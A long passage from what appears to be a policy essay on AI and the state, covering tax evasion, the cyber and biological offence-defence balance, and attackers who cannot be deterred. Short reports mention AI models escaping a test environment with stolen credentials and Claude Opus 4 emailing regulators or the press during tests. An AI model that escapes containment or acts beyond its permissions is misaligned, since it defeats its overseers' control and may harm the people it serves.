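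These figures are weak evidence that AI is replacing witnesses. A founder who starts alone can hire 50 people later, and many applications never lead to a working business. Stripe's count covers only its own customers. Global Times' *One-person companies gain ground as AI reshapes entrepreneurship in China* (2026) describes a clearer case, a hat exporter in Hangzhou who had planned to hire a team but now runs the business with 80 AI agents. Nothing suggests that he evades tax, and none of the figures measure whether one-person firms do.

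Employees also expose other kinds of corporate crime. Van Loo (2026), in *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, quotes a 2020 article by Jonathan West and James Bowman that calls employees "the single most significant source for detecting and preventing crime", ahead of regulators, police and auditors combined. Van Loo's examples include Theranos's dangerous blood tests and the fake accounts at Wells Fargo, but not tax evasion. He also describes how often employers ruin the careers of people who speak out, which suggests that any one employee is unlikely to talk.

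In *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026), HMRC, the UK tax authority, puts the gap between tax owed and tax paid at £59.2 billion and attributes 62 per cent of it to small businesses. But evasion accounts for only 12 per cent of the whole gap, compared with 35 per cent for carelessness and 16 per cent for error.

The small-business figure is also very uncertain. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) points out that about half of it, the part for corporation tax, is based on random audits of 337 businesses out of some 5.1 million. HMRC puts that part at between £9 billion and £23 billion. Small businesses' share of the total tax gap rose from around 40 to around 60 per cent between 2017-18 and 2021-22, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the cause. If many owners make mistakes on their returns, good AI bookkeeping could reduce the gap even as firms have fewer employees who could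 witness evasion.

### Records held outside the firm

Stripe could count one-person businesses because it handles their payments. A firm without employees still uses a bank, and usually a payment company and a platform such as an app store or online marketplace. Many governments require these intermediaries to report what sellers receive. EU countries have required this of online platforms since 2023, and Britain since 2024. A one-person firm that works for large companies is also easy to trace, because its customers record the payments as costs in their accounts.

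Such records reduce the number of witnesses the state needs. Suppose that outside records alone give the authorities a 30 per cent chance of discovering evasion. With a fine of 75 per cent and a 1 per cent chance that each person talks, the firm size at which evasion stops being profitable falls from 85 people to 49. For a one-person firm, outside records would have to give about a 57 per cent chance of discovery. No tax authority could audit that large a share of firms by hand, but software that compares every return with reports from banks and platforms might come close to that rate of discovery.

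These reports usually show a firm's sales but not its costs, and a business pays income tax on the difference. When Ecuador's tax authority told firms that it knew of sales they had not declared, many declared higher sales but also claimed higher costs, which cancelled out nearly all the extra tax. An AI-run firm may find this harder to do, because its main costs are for computing power and the use of AI models, which it buys from large suppliers whose invoices an inspector can check.

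VAT makes businesses check one another in a similar way. Each business pays tax on its sales and deducts the tax on its purchases, so the seller benefits from reporting a low price and the buyer from reporting a high one. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite an experiment in Chile in which audit threats had much less effect on transactions that both buyer and seller reported, which suggests that there was less evasion in those transactions to correct.

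Tax authorities can make this comparison quickly if businesses have to send electronic invoices through a system that officials can read. Italy has required most businesses to do this since 2019. Britain plans to make electronic VAT invoices compulsory in April 2029, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

The check is weakest at the last sale, because a consumer can't deduct the tax and has no reason to want an accurate invoice. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez warn that VAT would break down, starting there, if every business were small and kept no formal records. One-person firms that sell through a large platform avoid this problem because the platform keeps its own records. Governments can also give consumers a reason to ask for receipts, as the Brazilian state of São Paulo did with tax rebates and lottery tickets. The receipts let the state check shops' reported income, much as employees' records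 let it check a firm's payroll. Retailers' reported sales rose by at least 21 per cent over four years.

### If customers pay in self-held crypto

Tax authorities are extending third-party reporting to crypto-assets such as Bitcoin. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a standard that requires exchanges and brokers to identify their customers and report their transactions. Exchanges in the EU and Britain began to collect this information in January 2026, and governments plan to start sharing it with each other in 2027. American brokers have had to report their customers' crypto sales since the 2025 tax year.

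But people can keep crypto in wallets they control themselves and pay each other without any company in between. An exchange must report how much a customer sends to such wallets, but it can't report what the customer does with the money afterwards.

A one-person software firm might have its customers pay straight into the owner's cryptocurrency wallet. Public ledgers like Bitcoin's list each payment under an address instead of a name. A tax inspector could buy the software, see which address received the money, and examine the other payments to that address. This would be much harder if the currency were designed to hide such details or if the owner used a new address for each sale.

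The owner still has to pay for housing and food. If he sells crypto for ordinary money, the exchange reports the sale. If he buys a house, the authorities may ask how someone with so little declared income could afford it. These checks would weaken if shops and landlords widely accepted crypto. Firms without staff could switch to crypto sooner than others, because they have no wages to pay in ordinary money and some hosting companies already accept crypto for computing power.

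Customers have less reason to change. Businesses need invoices to deduct their costs, and consumers who pay by card can often get their money back if a seller cheats them. A seller could offer a discount funded by evading tax, but he would have to advertise it to strangers, any of whom could report him.

Even when an exchange reports, people may not pay. Economists who matched Norwegian trading records with tax returns found in 2024 that most crypto investors failed to declare their holdings, including many who used exchanges that shared data with the tax authority. Most of them owed little, so pursuing each one could cost more than it raised. The IRS says it can't yet estimate how much tax Americans evade through crypto because its staff need time to develop expertise and complete enough audits.

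If payments between self-held wallets became normal, governments could rely more on taxes on things that are hard to hide, such as land, buildings and imported goods. These taxes would keep a state running, but states that depended on them a century ago typically collected less than a tenth of national income. A government that now spends four or five times that share would find it very hard to replace income tax and VAT with them.

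### Software as a witness

An AI agent that keeps a firm's accounts can also leave evidence of tax evasion. Accounting software often logs every change to the books, and a closed model's developer may have kept any requests from the owner to hide income. Tax inspectors could demand these records if the law allowed it, but an owner who ran the model privately could have deleted them.

Governments already use machines to make sales harder to hide. Since 2020, Germany has required electronic cash registers to have a security module, which records each sale in a form the shopkeeper can't secretly alter. Governments could impose similar rules on AI accounting agents, at least for firms that use commercial software.

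An AI agent might also report its owner. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or the press about apparent fraud when it had access to email and was told to act boldly. Such reports could harm honest businesses, because the model may mistake legitimate activity for fraud. Owners who wanted to cheat would choose a model that would not report them.

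Eighty AI agents would also not be as good as 80 employees as witnesses. The formula (1 − ε)^N applies only if each witness decides independently, and copies of the same AI model are likely to respond to the same evidence in the same way. In the formula, 80 identical agents may therefore count as only one additional witness.

AI could also help outsiders find tax evasion. New York law allows people who have never worked for a company to sue over its unpaid state taxes and keep part of the money recovered. The telephone company Sprint paid $330 million in 2018 to settle a case brought under that law. Software could search public records for similar cases much more cheaply than lawyers can. It would probably find more cases among large companies, which publish accounts and have many customers, than among one-person firms.

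### How tax authorities use AI

Tax authorities already use AI to decide which returns to examine. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These figures exaggerate the growth, because the IRS had started 43 projects before August 2022 but listed them only later. Still, it began 84 of the 126 between June 2022 and June 2025. About three in five were still in development.

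Of the 126 uses, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. In most cases, software analyses many returns or fraud reports and gives each a risk score or recommendation. An official then decides whether to open an audit or investigation.

The IRS says that one automated programme, which screens individual returns for signs of fraud, prevented $88 billion in invalid refunds between 2018 and 2024. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud still costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, or about 2 to 6 per cent of the tax owed.

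The IRS has lost many of the people it needs to develop these tools and act on the results. Its research and analytics unit told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of the unit's staff, between January and May 2025. A separate technology team lost half its staff and paused or stopped supporting 10 of its 11 AI projects. One official said that the agency might not deploy a model for choosing returns to audit because it might have nobody to carry out the audits.

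Fewer audits can also make the software worse. The IRS trains its models on past audits, which show whether suspicious returns turned out to be wrong. When the law changes and people find new ways to cheat, the models need new examples, and IRS officials told GAO that the agency may not have enough.

The number of IRS audits has already fallen. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that the IRS started 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2024. Taxgirl (2026) gives a smaller drop of about a fifth, from about 387,000 to about 307,000. According to Kiplinger, audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more fell from 6,786 in 2025 to 2,264 in 2026.

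The Danish experiment suggests that these cuts will make little difference to how people report their wages. They are more likely to affect business owners, who have more reason to fear an audit because third parties often don't report their income. If AI increases the number of one-person firms, the IRS will need more auditors or much better records from third parties. Britain is spending £1.7 billion over four years to hire 5,500 more compliance staff and 2,400 more people to collect tax debts.

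## Whether attack or defence gains as capability spreads

AI that helps people carry out attacks also helps the people they target. A thief and a bank, for example, can use the same model to look for faults in the bank's software. When both sides have the model, the outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack. A state can cope with a much larger number of capable offenders if defence takes fewer resources, but if attack takes fewer, the spread of AI could leave the state less safe even though its own tools have improved.

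### A theory about war

The idea comes from the study of war. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why states that want only safety still end up in arms races and wars. One state's army frightens its neighbours, who enlarge their own armies, which frightens the first state. Jervis argued that this danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending, because each state then has a reason to strike first.

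Later researchers disagreed about how to measure the balance. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, calls the literature confused even about its central variables. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann propose comparing what an attacker must spend to take territory with what the defender has spent protecting it. If it takes $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1.

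But the ratio is hard to know before a war, and governments have got it badly wrong. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, mention the common explanation that the slaughter of the First World War surprised Europe because its leaders had not understood how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders.

Another criticism is that the same weapon can be used for both attack and defence, as a tank can take ground or hold it. The overlap is even greater in computing, where companies test their security by paying people to break in.

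### Skill and organisation

Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that whether attackers have the advantage online depends on who is attacking whom, and for what purpose. Many officials assume that attackers have it because break-ins are so common. Slayton instead compares the value of an operation with its cost, for each side. The same criminal might easily steal from a dental practice but fail against a bank with its own security team.

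Large computer systems contain many flaws, so a defender is unlikely to find them all before attackers do. But the defender has full access to the system, can check software before using it and can install updates promptly. The Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a 2017 summary of Slayton's research, attributes most failures of defence to poor management. Attackers also tend to have simpler goals, such as copying a company's files, which is much easier than making its machinery fail in a particular way.

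Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers needed expensive and risky spying to learn how Iranian engineers ran the centrifuges. Skilled labour was the largest cost for both sides.

AI makes skilled labour cheaper for both attackers and defenders, but it does less to fix poor management. A small hospital can now get good advice on securing its network but may still have nobody with the time or authority to act on it. If so, expert-level AI should help well-run organisations most and leave badly run ones more exposed than before.

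### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe find that when attacker and defender increase their investment by the same proportion, the increase can favour attack at first and defence later. A cost ratio of 3 to 1 therefore may not mean that $6 million would overcome a $2 million defence.

In their model of an invasion, a defender has to guard a border without knowing where the attack will come. Suppose there are ten crossings, at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each, and an attacker loses two soldiers for every defender at a crossing. With 1,000 soldiers, the defender can put only 100 at each crossing. An attacker with the same number sends them all to one crossing, loses 200 and gets 800 through. If both armies double, the attacker gets 1,200 through at two crossings. But with 4,000 soldiers on each side only 800 get through, and with 5,000 none do, because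 the defender then has 500 soldiers at every crossing, enough to stop the 1,000 attackers who can fight there.

The same reversal happens in other conflicts if defenders can eventually cover every point of attack, and if full cover at a point is enough to stop an attack there. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the first condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. So 10 missiles produce 2.5 hits and 100 produce 25. More investment on both sides leads to more hits, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors.

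### An example with software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other main example is the search for software flaws. Suppose that an attacker and a defender each find a given flaw with probability p, independently, and that the defender patches every flaw it finds. The attacker can exploit a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender doesn't, which happens with probability p(1 − p). This is 0.09 when p is 0.1, rises to 0.25 when p is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when p is 0.9. As both sides' tools improve, the attacker at first finds more flaws that the defender has missed, but later finds fewer because the defender misses so few.

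In practice, defenders don't patch every flaw they find. If they never patch 30 per cent of them, the share of flaws open to attack becomes p(1 − 0.7p). The table shows the results for this case and for one in which they never patch 60 per cent.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Open to attack if defenders patch every flaw they find | If they never patch 30% | If they never patch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
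| 0.1 | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 60% |

When tools for finding software flaws are weak, patching hardly matters, because attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaw. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders therefore gain little from looking for flaws. But when the tools find nearly everything, the share of flaws open to attack is almost the same as the share that defenders never patch. If defenders leave half or more unpatched, each improvement in the tools helps attackers, however good the tools become.

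Assuming that the two sides search independently may be too pessimistic about AI. An attacker and a defender who use the same model will probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this overlap to favour the defender. In the extreme case, the attacker finds only flaws that the defender also knows about. At p = 0.5, if 30 per cent of the flaws the defender finds are never patched, 15 per cent of all flaws would be open to attack instead of 33 per cent.

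Defenders may also have better tools, since the best closed models are ahead of the open ones. If the defender finds 90 per cent of flaws and the attacker finds 50 per cent, and if, as before, 30 per cent of the flaws the defender finds are never patched, about 19 per cent of all flaws are open to attack. This advantage would shrink as open models caught up.

The example may be too optimistic because it leaves out new flaws. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn that people with little programming experience are using AI to write software, and that companies then adopt some of it. Defence wins in the long run only if defenders remove flaws faster than people and AI create them.

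### AI is finding flaws faster

AI has clearly become better at finding software flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that AI found 77 per cent of the flaws that organisers had planted in real software for a US government competition. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the final in August 2025, says the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. Anthropic said in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

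Defenders have already used AI to find flaws before attackers exploit them. In 2025 Google said that its Big Sleep agent had found one that attackers were preparing to use, which let the company block them.

AI is also getting better at carrying out attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It found that, over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. No model completed the whole attack, and the NCSC found that the models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect.

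By July, some models could complete a comparable exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated, weakly defended company network. The open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running its own code, while the best closed models did so for about 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

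Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the attackers had to check its output because it invented results. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and systems nobody had updated. They conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into well-maintained systems.

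That conclusion may already be too reassuring. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves describe how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and reached the working systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The models had obtained credentials and found a previously unknown flaw, which no update could have fixed in advance. Better isolation of the test might still have contained them.

### Defenders patch too slowly

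Attackers often exploit software flaws after the maker has released a patch, because the patch helps them find the flaw. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. It counted only flaws that attackers exploited, so the typical flaw is less urgent to patch than this suggests.

Owners were much slower to fix flaws. The telecom company Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited. Its 2025 report found that over the year organisations had fully fixed only 54 per cent of the flaws it examined in devices that connect their networks to the internet, such as firewalls. Exploitation had therefore become faster than patching even before the models of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski think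 the immediate problem may be AI finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

AI can write a patch quickly, but somebody must check that it doesn't break anything and then install it. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve an update, and a factory may have to stop production to install one. Attackers don't need anyone's approval and can tolerate mistakes. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical industries hesitate to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality.

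Many important programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to spend time on every report of a flaw, good or bad. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying for such reports because they had received too many worthless ones, many written by AI. Yet other researchers had recently used AI tools to find dozens of genuine bugs in curl.

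Organisations that are slow to install patches can cause harm well beyond their own computers. Microsoft released a patch two months before the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017. WannaCry still disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. A 22-year-old British researcher did much to stop it, so skilled individuals can help defenders too.

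Measures other than patching also protect systems, even against flaws that nobody has found yet. A second login check can stop an attacker who has stolen a password, and dividing a network into separate parts limits how far an intruder gets. A company with offline backups can restore its files without paying a ransom. AI could also help replace old code with safer versions, which would remove whole classes of flaws. But small organisations are often slow to adopt these measures, just as they are slow to patch.

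AI's overall effect on crime is still unclear. Bengio and colleagues found reports of large increases in ransomware and data theft between 2024 and 2025, but judged AI's contribution to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. That period ended before AI's hacking ability improved sharply in 2026.

### Why biology and physical attacks differ

Software defenders at least have the advantage that a maker can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They argue that this depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and on whether defenders can use it to build and deploy an adequate defence. Disclosing software flaws often helps defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same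 will hold for AI research.

The table applies these questions about defence to three kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Can a fix exist? | How quickly can it spread? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Usually, as a patch | Hours for devices that update automatically, years for some old equipment | The maker and every owner |
| Biological | Sometimes, as a vaccine, treatment or cleaner air | Usually months or years | Scientists, regulators, manufacturers, health services and the public |
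| Physical | Partly, through barriers, guards and detection | One site at a time | Police and the owners of each site |

Bengio and colleagues cite a study for the view that biology currently favours offence and that AI may increase this advantage. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. According to Turner's summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), four of the study's five comparisons between attackers and defenders favour attackers.

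A pathogen spreads exponentially, while a vaccine has to be developed, tested, approved and manufactured. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions. Defenders must prepare for all of the more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and an attacker can choose any one of them. An attacker who fails can also try again, and a single success could be disastrous. Defenders' only advantage is better access to money, equipment and scientific knowledge, and that advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

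Some of these comparisons probably overstate the attacker's advantage. Most of the 1,500 pathogens could not cause a pandemic, so defenders can concentrate on fewer. A failed attempt can also lead to an arrest, especially if the attacker has to buy more materials. And the cost comparison leaves out natural outbreaks, which justify much of the spending on vaccines even without an attack.

Defenders could improve their position with measures that work against many pathogens at once. Turner mentions disinfecting air and surfaces and diagnosing infections quickly. Clean indoor air resembles the fully guarded border in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, because it can slow an airborne disease that nobody has identified yet. But the equipment would take years to install in enough buildings, and it does little against diseases that spread in other ways.

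With physical attacks, it is harder to say which side gains. An attacker who learns from AI how to plan an attack still has to obtain a weapon and reach the target, but defenders can't post a guard at every station and school. Cheap drones have made defence harder. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites counts of drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. It attributes the spread of the ability to carry out such attacks so far to human skill rather than AI.

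Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defensive drones, unlike interceptor missiles, might eventually fill the air around a target in large numbers, but they consider this far from certain. Even if this worked, the drones would protect only places worth the expense, and an attacker could choose somewhere else.

Kempkey and colleagues calculate the expected harm from terrorism by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the severity of a successful attack. They expect AI to increase the number of attempts and their success rate more than their severity, which physical obstacles still limit. If attempts and the success rate both doubled, expected harm would quadruple with no change in severity.

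### When one person attacks and a state defends

Jervis was writing about roughly similar kinds of states. An individual has far fewer resources than a state, but may be one of many, and a state must protect a whole country. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, says attackers have traditionally had the advantage online because defenders have to secure everything, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

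Suppose that 1,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding at a serious attack in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If better defences cut each person's chance to one in 10,000, the chance of at least one success falls to about 10 per cent, but it returns to 63 per cent if AI raises the number of capable and willing people to 10,000. The state can tolerate some ordinary fraud while trying to keep the total down, but it cannot tolerate even one successful attack that could kill thousands.

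An attacker also has to avoid detection. Someone who gets into a company's network may need dozens of further steps to reach anything valuable, and each might set off an alarm. If each of 32 steps has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, the attacker has only a 19 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. The defender can stop the attack by detecting a single step, provided that someone responds to the alarm in time.

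CNAS lists the rising cost of using the most advanced AI as one development that could favour attackers. An attacker can spend a large budget on one target, while a defender has to spread its budget over everything it owns. This helps criminal groups and hostile governments more than individuals, most of whom have little to spend. A state could outspend any individual on AI and share the results with everyone it protects.

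Defenders can leave far fewer flaws open to attack by sharing what they find. Suppose ten attackers search the same software, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a given flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 65 per cent. If an organisation with the same 10 per cent chance searched alone and patched everything it found, about 59 per cent of flaws would still be open to attack. If ten such organisations shared their discoveries and patched them all, the figure would fall to 23 per cent. With 30 organisations, it would be about 3 per cent.

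Some organisations would still not install the patches, but a state can sometimes act for them. In April 2021 a US court let the FBI remove hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers whose owners had not removed them. The FBI did not fix the underlying flaw, so the owners still had to install the patch. Many people would also object to the police altering their computers, even to protect them.

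Individuals may gain more from open models than the state's existing adversaries do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer's choice between restricting an AI model and publishing it. Sophisticated attackers can often steal a restricted model, imitate it or find a substitute. With the paper's illustrative figures, they have a 61 per cent chance of getting an equivalent within a year, compared with 50 per cent for ordinary defenders. Publication therefore adds more to ordinary defenders' capabilities than to those of sophisticated attackers.

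But amateurs with no other way to get such a model gain the most from publication. Commey's figures are assumptions, and changing them changes which policy comes out best. Whether someone has other access still matters to the state, because a policy that barely slows a foreign intelligence service might substantially delay an amateur. It might also delay a volunteer who maintains free software, which is one argument for giving such maintainers early access.

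The state sometimes benefits from weak defences, because its intelligence agencies exploit software flaws that they keep secret. The WannaCry attack, which harmed British hospitals, spread with a tool that the NSA had developed to exploit such a flaw. Hackers had stolen the tool and published it, and the US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. The NSA had kept the flaw for its own use and told Microsoft about it only after learning of the theft.

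Police also rely on flaws to get into suspects' phones when they can't break the encryption. If AI helped phone makers find and patch nearly every flaw, ordinary people would be safer from thieves and foreign spies, but detectives would lose one of their main ways around encryption.

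## Individuals who cannot be deterred

A state can tolerate imperfect defences as long as fear of punishment keeps most people from testing them. Someone who plans mass murder may not fear punishment, because he expects to die in the attack or thinks his cause is worth a life in prison. Such people have always existed, but few have had the skill to do harm on a very large scale. If AI gives them expert help, the state will have to stop them by means other than the threat of punishment.

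### What a threat needs in order to work

A threat of punishment can deter someone only if the state could identify him afterwards, he has something to lose, and he believes the state would act. He must also believe that the state will leave him alone if he holds back, since someone who expects punishment either way gains nothing by holding back.

Identifying an attacker can take years. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI first pursued the wrong man, whom the government later paid $5.8 million. Investigators took nearly seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins, a government anthrax researcher, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

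Suicide attackers are willing to die, so threats of death or prison do not deter them. The people who help them usually want to live, and Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins argued in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (2002) that governments can still threaten a terrorist network's financiers, suppliers and hosts. An attacker who gets technical help from an AI model needs fewer helpers, which leaves the state with fewer people to threaten.

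| Attacker | Can the state identify them? | Do they have something to lose? | Would they believe the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who sabotages an employer | Usually | Job, savings, freedom | Usually |
| Armed group that governs territory | Usually | Land, income, leaders' lives | Often |
| Criminal hacker whom a foreign government protects | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely, while they stay there |
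| Suicide attacker | Usually, but too late | Little except the success of the attack | Perhaps, but it makes little difference |
| Someone who releases a disease in secret | Perhaps not for years | Often | Only if they expect investigators to trace them |

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if mass destruction became easy. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody knew this before scientists investigated the physics. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

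In his story, the US government tries to ban nuclear physics, but researchers elsewhere rediscover the secret and somebody publishes it. Governments then try to confiscate glass and batteries, which are everywhere. In the optimistic version, extortionists, fanatics and the merely curious destroy many cities, and the survivors live under constant surveillance and harsh punishment. In the other version, society breaks up into factions that fight with nuclear weapons.

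Bostrom argues that the real world could come to resemble this story. Researchers keep making discoveries and cannot undo them, so one day they may find something as destructive and nearly as easy to use. In any large population, a few people would use it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they lost a great deal themselves. States cannot currently watch people closely enough to stop all of them, so devastation would then be almost certain. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade.

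Punishment would not prevent these attacks even if the police caught every attacker, because the attackers accept the consequences. Persuasion would help only a little. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to cause a disaster, and the number needed to cause it could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Persuading half of them not to take part would prevent the disaster only if more than 5,000 were needed, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

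Bostrom concludes that a state facing such a technology would need preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. His example is a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. Software monitors the recordings, and officials check them when the software raises an alarm. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom admits that it could protect despots and doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh that danger. But he doubts that governments could wait for the threat to appear, because the system would take years to build.

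### Objections to the argument

Bostrom leaves open whether the dangerous invention exists, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Protective inventions may also arrive in time. Bostrom acknowledges this and recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Anyone who expects clean indoor air or better vaccines to make a deliberate epidemic manageable has less reason to accept the surveillance he discusses.

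Surveillance, like a filter on 3D printers, would mostly flag harmless cases because attackers are so rare. If 10 people in a population of 100 million are plotting mass murder, software that wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 each year would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even to reach that ratio, the software could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 100,000 each year.

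The most serious objection is that the people running the system could abuse their power. Governments killed tens of millions of their own subjects in the twentieth century, far more than private terrorists did. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that threats of retaliation fail as the number of armed parties grows, so a central authority must control the most destructive weapons. A commenter replies that ordinary people gained political power when a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, and that they will keep it only while they can still threaten the powerful. This may be right about rifles, but it is much less persuasive about a disease that would kill peasants and knights alike.

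### The arithmetic of rare intent

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would attempt mass murder in a given year if able to, and that ability and willingness are unrelated.

| People with the ability | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One in a thousand years | About 1% |
| 1 million | One in ten years | About 63% |
| 100 million | Ten a year | Nearly 100% |

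Nobody in this example has become more violent. A society could therefore go centuries without a particular kind of attack, conclude that people don't want to carry one out, and then see several in a year once the ability to do so had spread.

The rate of one in ten million isn't absurd. In recent years the United States has had roughly half a dozen public mass shootings a year in which at least four victims died, or about one for every 50 million residents, not counting failed attempts. But many people who would shoot their former colleagues don't want to kill thousands of strangers, so the rate for the worst attacks could be far lower.

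Specialists may also be less willing than other people to make an attempt, because they have careers to lose and spend years training among colleagues who might notice something wrong. If they were only a tenth as willing, 10,000 specialists would make one attempt in 10,000 years. Once a downloaded model could replace the training, people could become capable without these restraints, and the number of attempts would grow even faster than the number of capable people.

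The evidence for such a filter is mixed. Ivins was an expert, and the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found that engineering was the most common subject among militants who had been to university. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, far fewer than nerve gas could have killed. Terrorists' technical education has rarely been enough to produce such weapons.

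Al-Qaeda also invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons but has not yet shown that it can use them in an operation, as Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) note in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. Better advice might remove some of the obstacles that stopped these groups, but the laboratory trials with novices suggest that advice from 2025 models would not have removed most of them.

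Many plots also fail because somebody notices them. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2024 that it and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage plots since March 2017. A US Secret Service review of 173 mass attacks in public places between 2016 and 2020 found that most of the attackers had behaved in ways that worried people around them, but nobody had acted on those warnings effectively enough to stop them. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the 100 million capable people in the table would still carry out one successful attack a year.

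### Could AI create willing attackers?

AI might also change how many people want to attack. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and had discussed the plan with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend. The case shows that a chatbot can fail to discourage a would-be killer, but he might have gone to the castle even without it.

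Glazzard and colleagues think people become terrorists through a messy social process that nobody has shown how to automate. They add that AI-written propaganda must compete for attention with everything else people produce with AI. *When AI Agents Recruit* expresses more concern about agents that can remember earlier conversations and pursue a goal over many steps. Such an agent could do some of a human recruiter's work, though this is a forecast of what recruiters might do.

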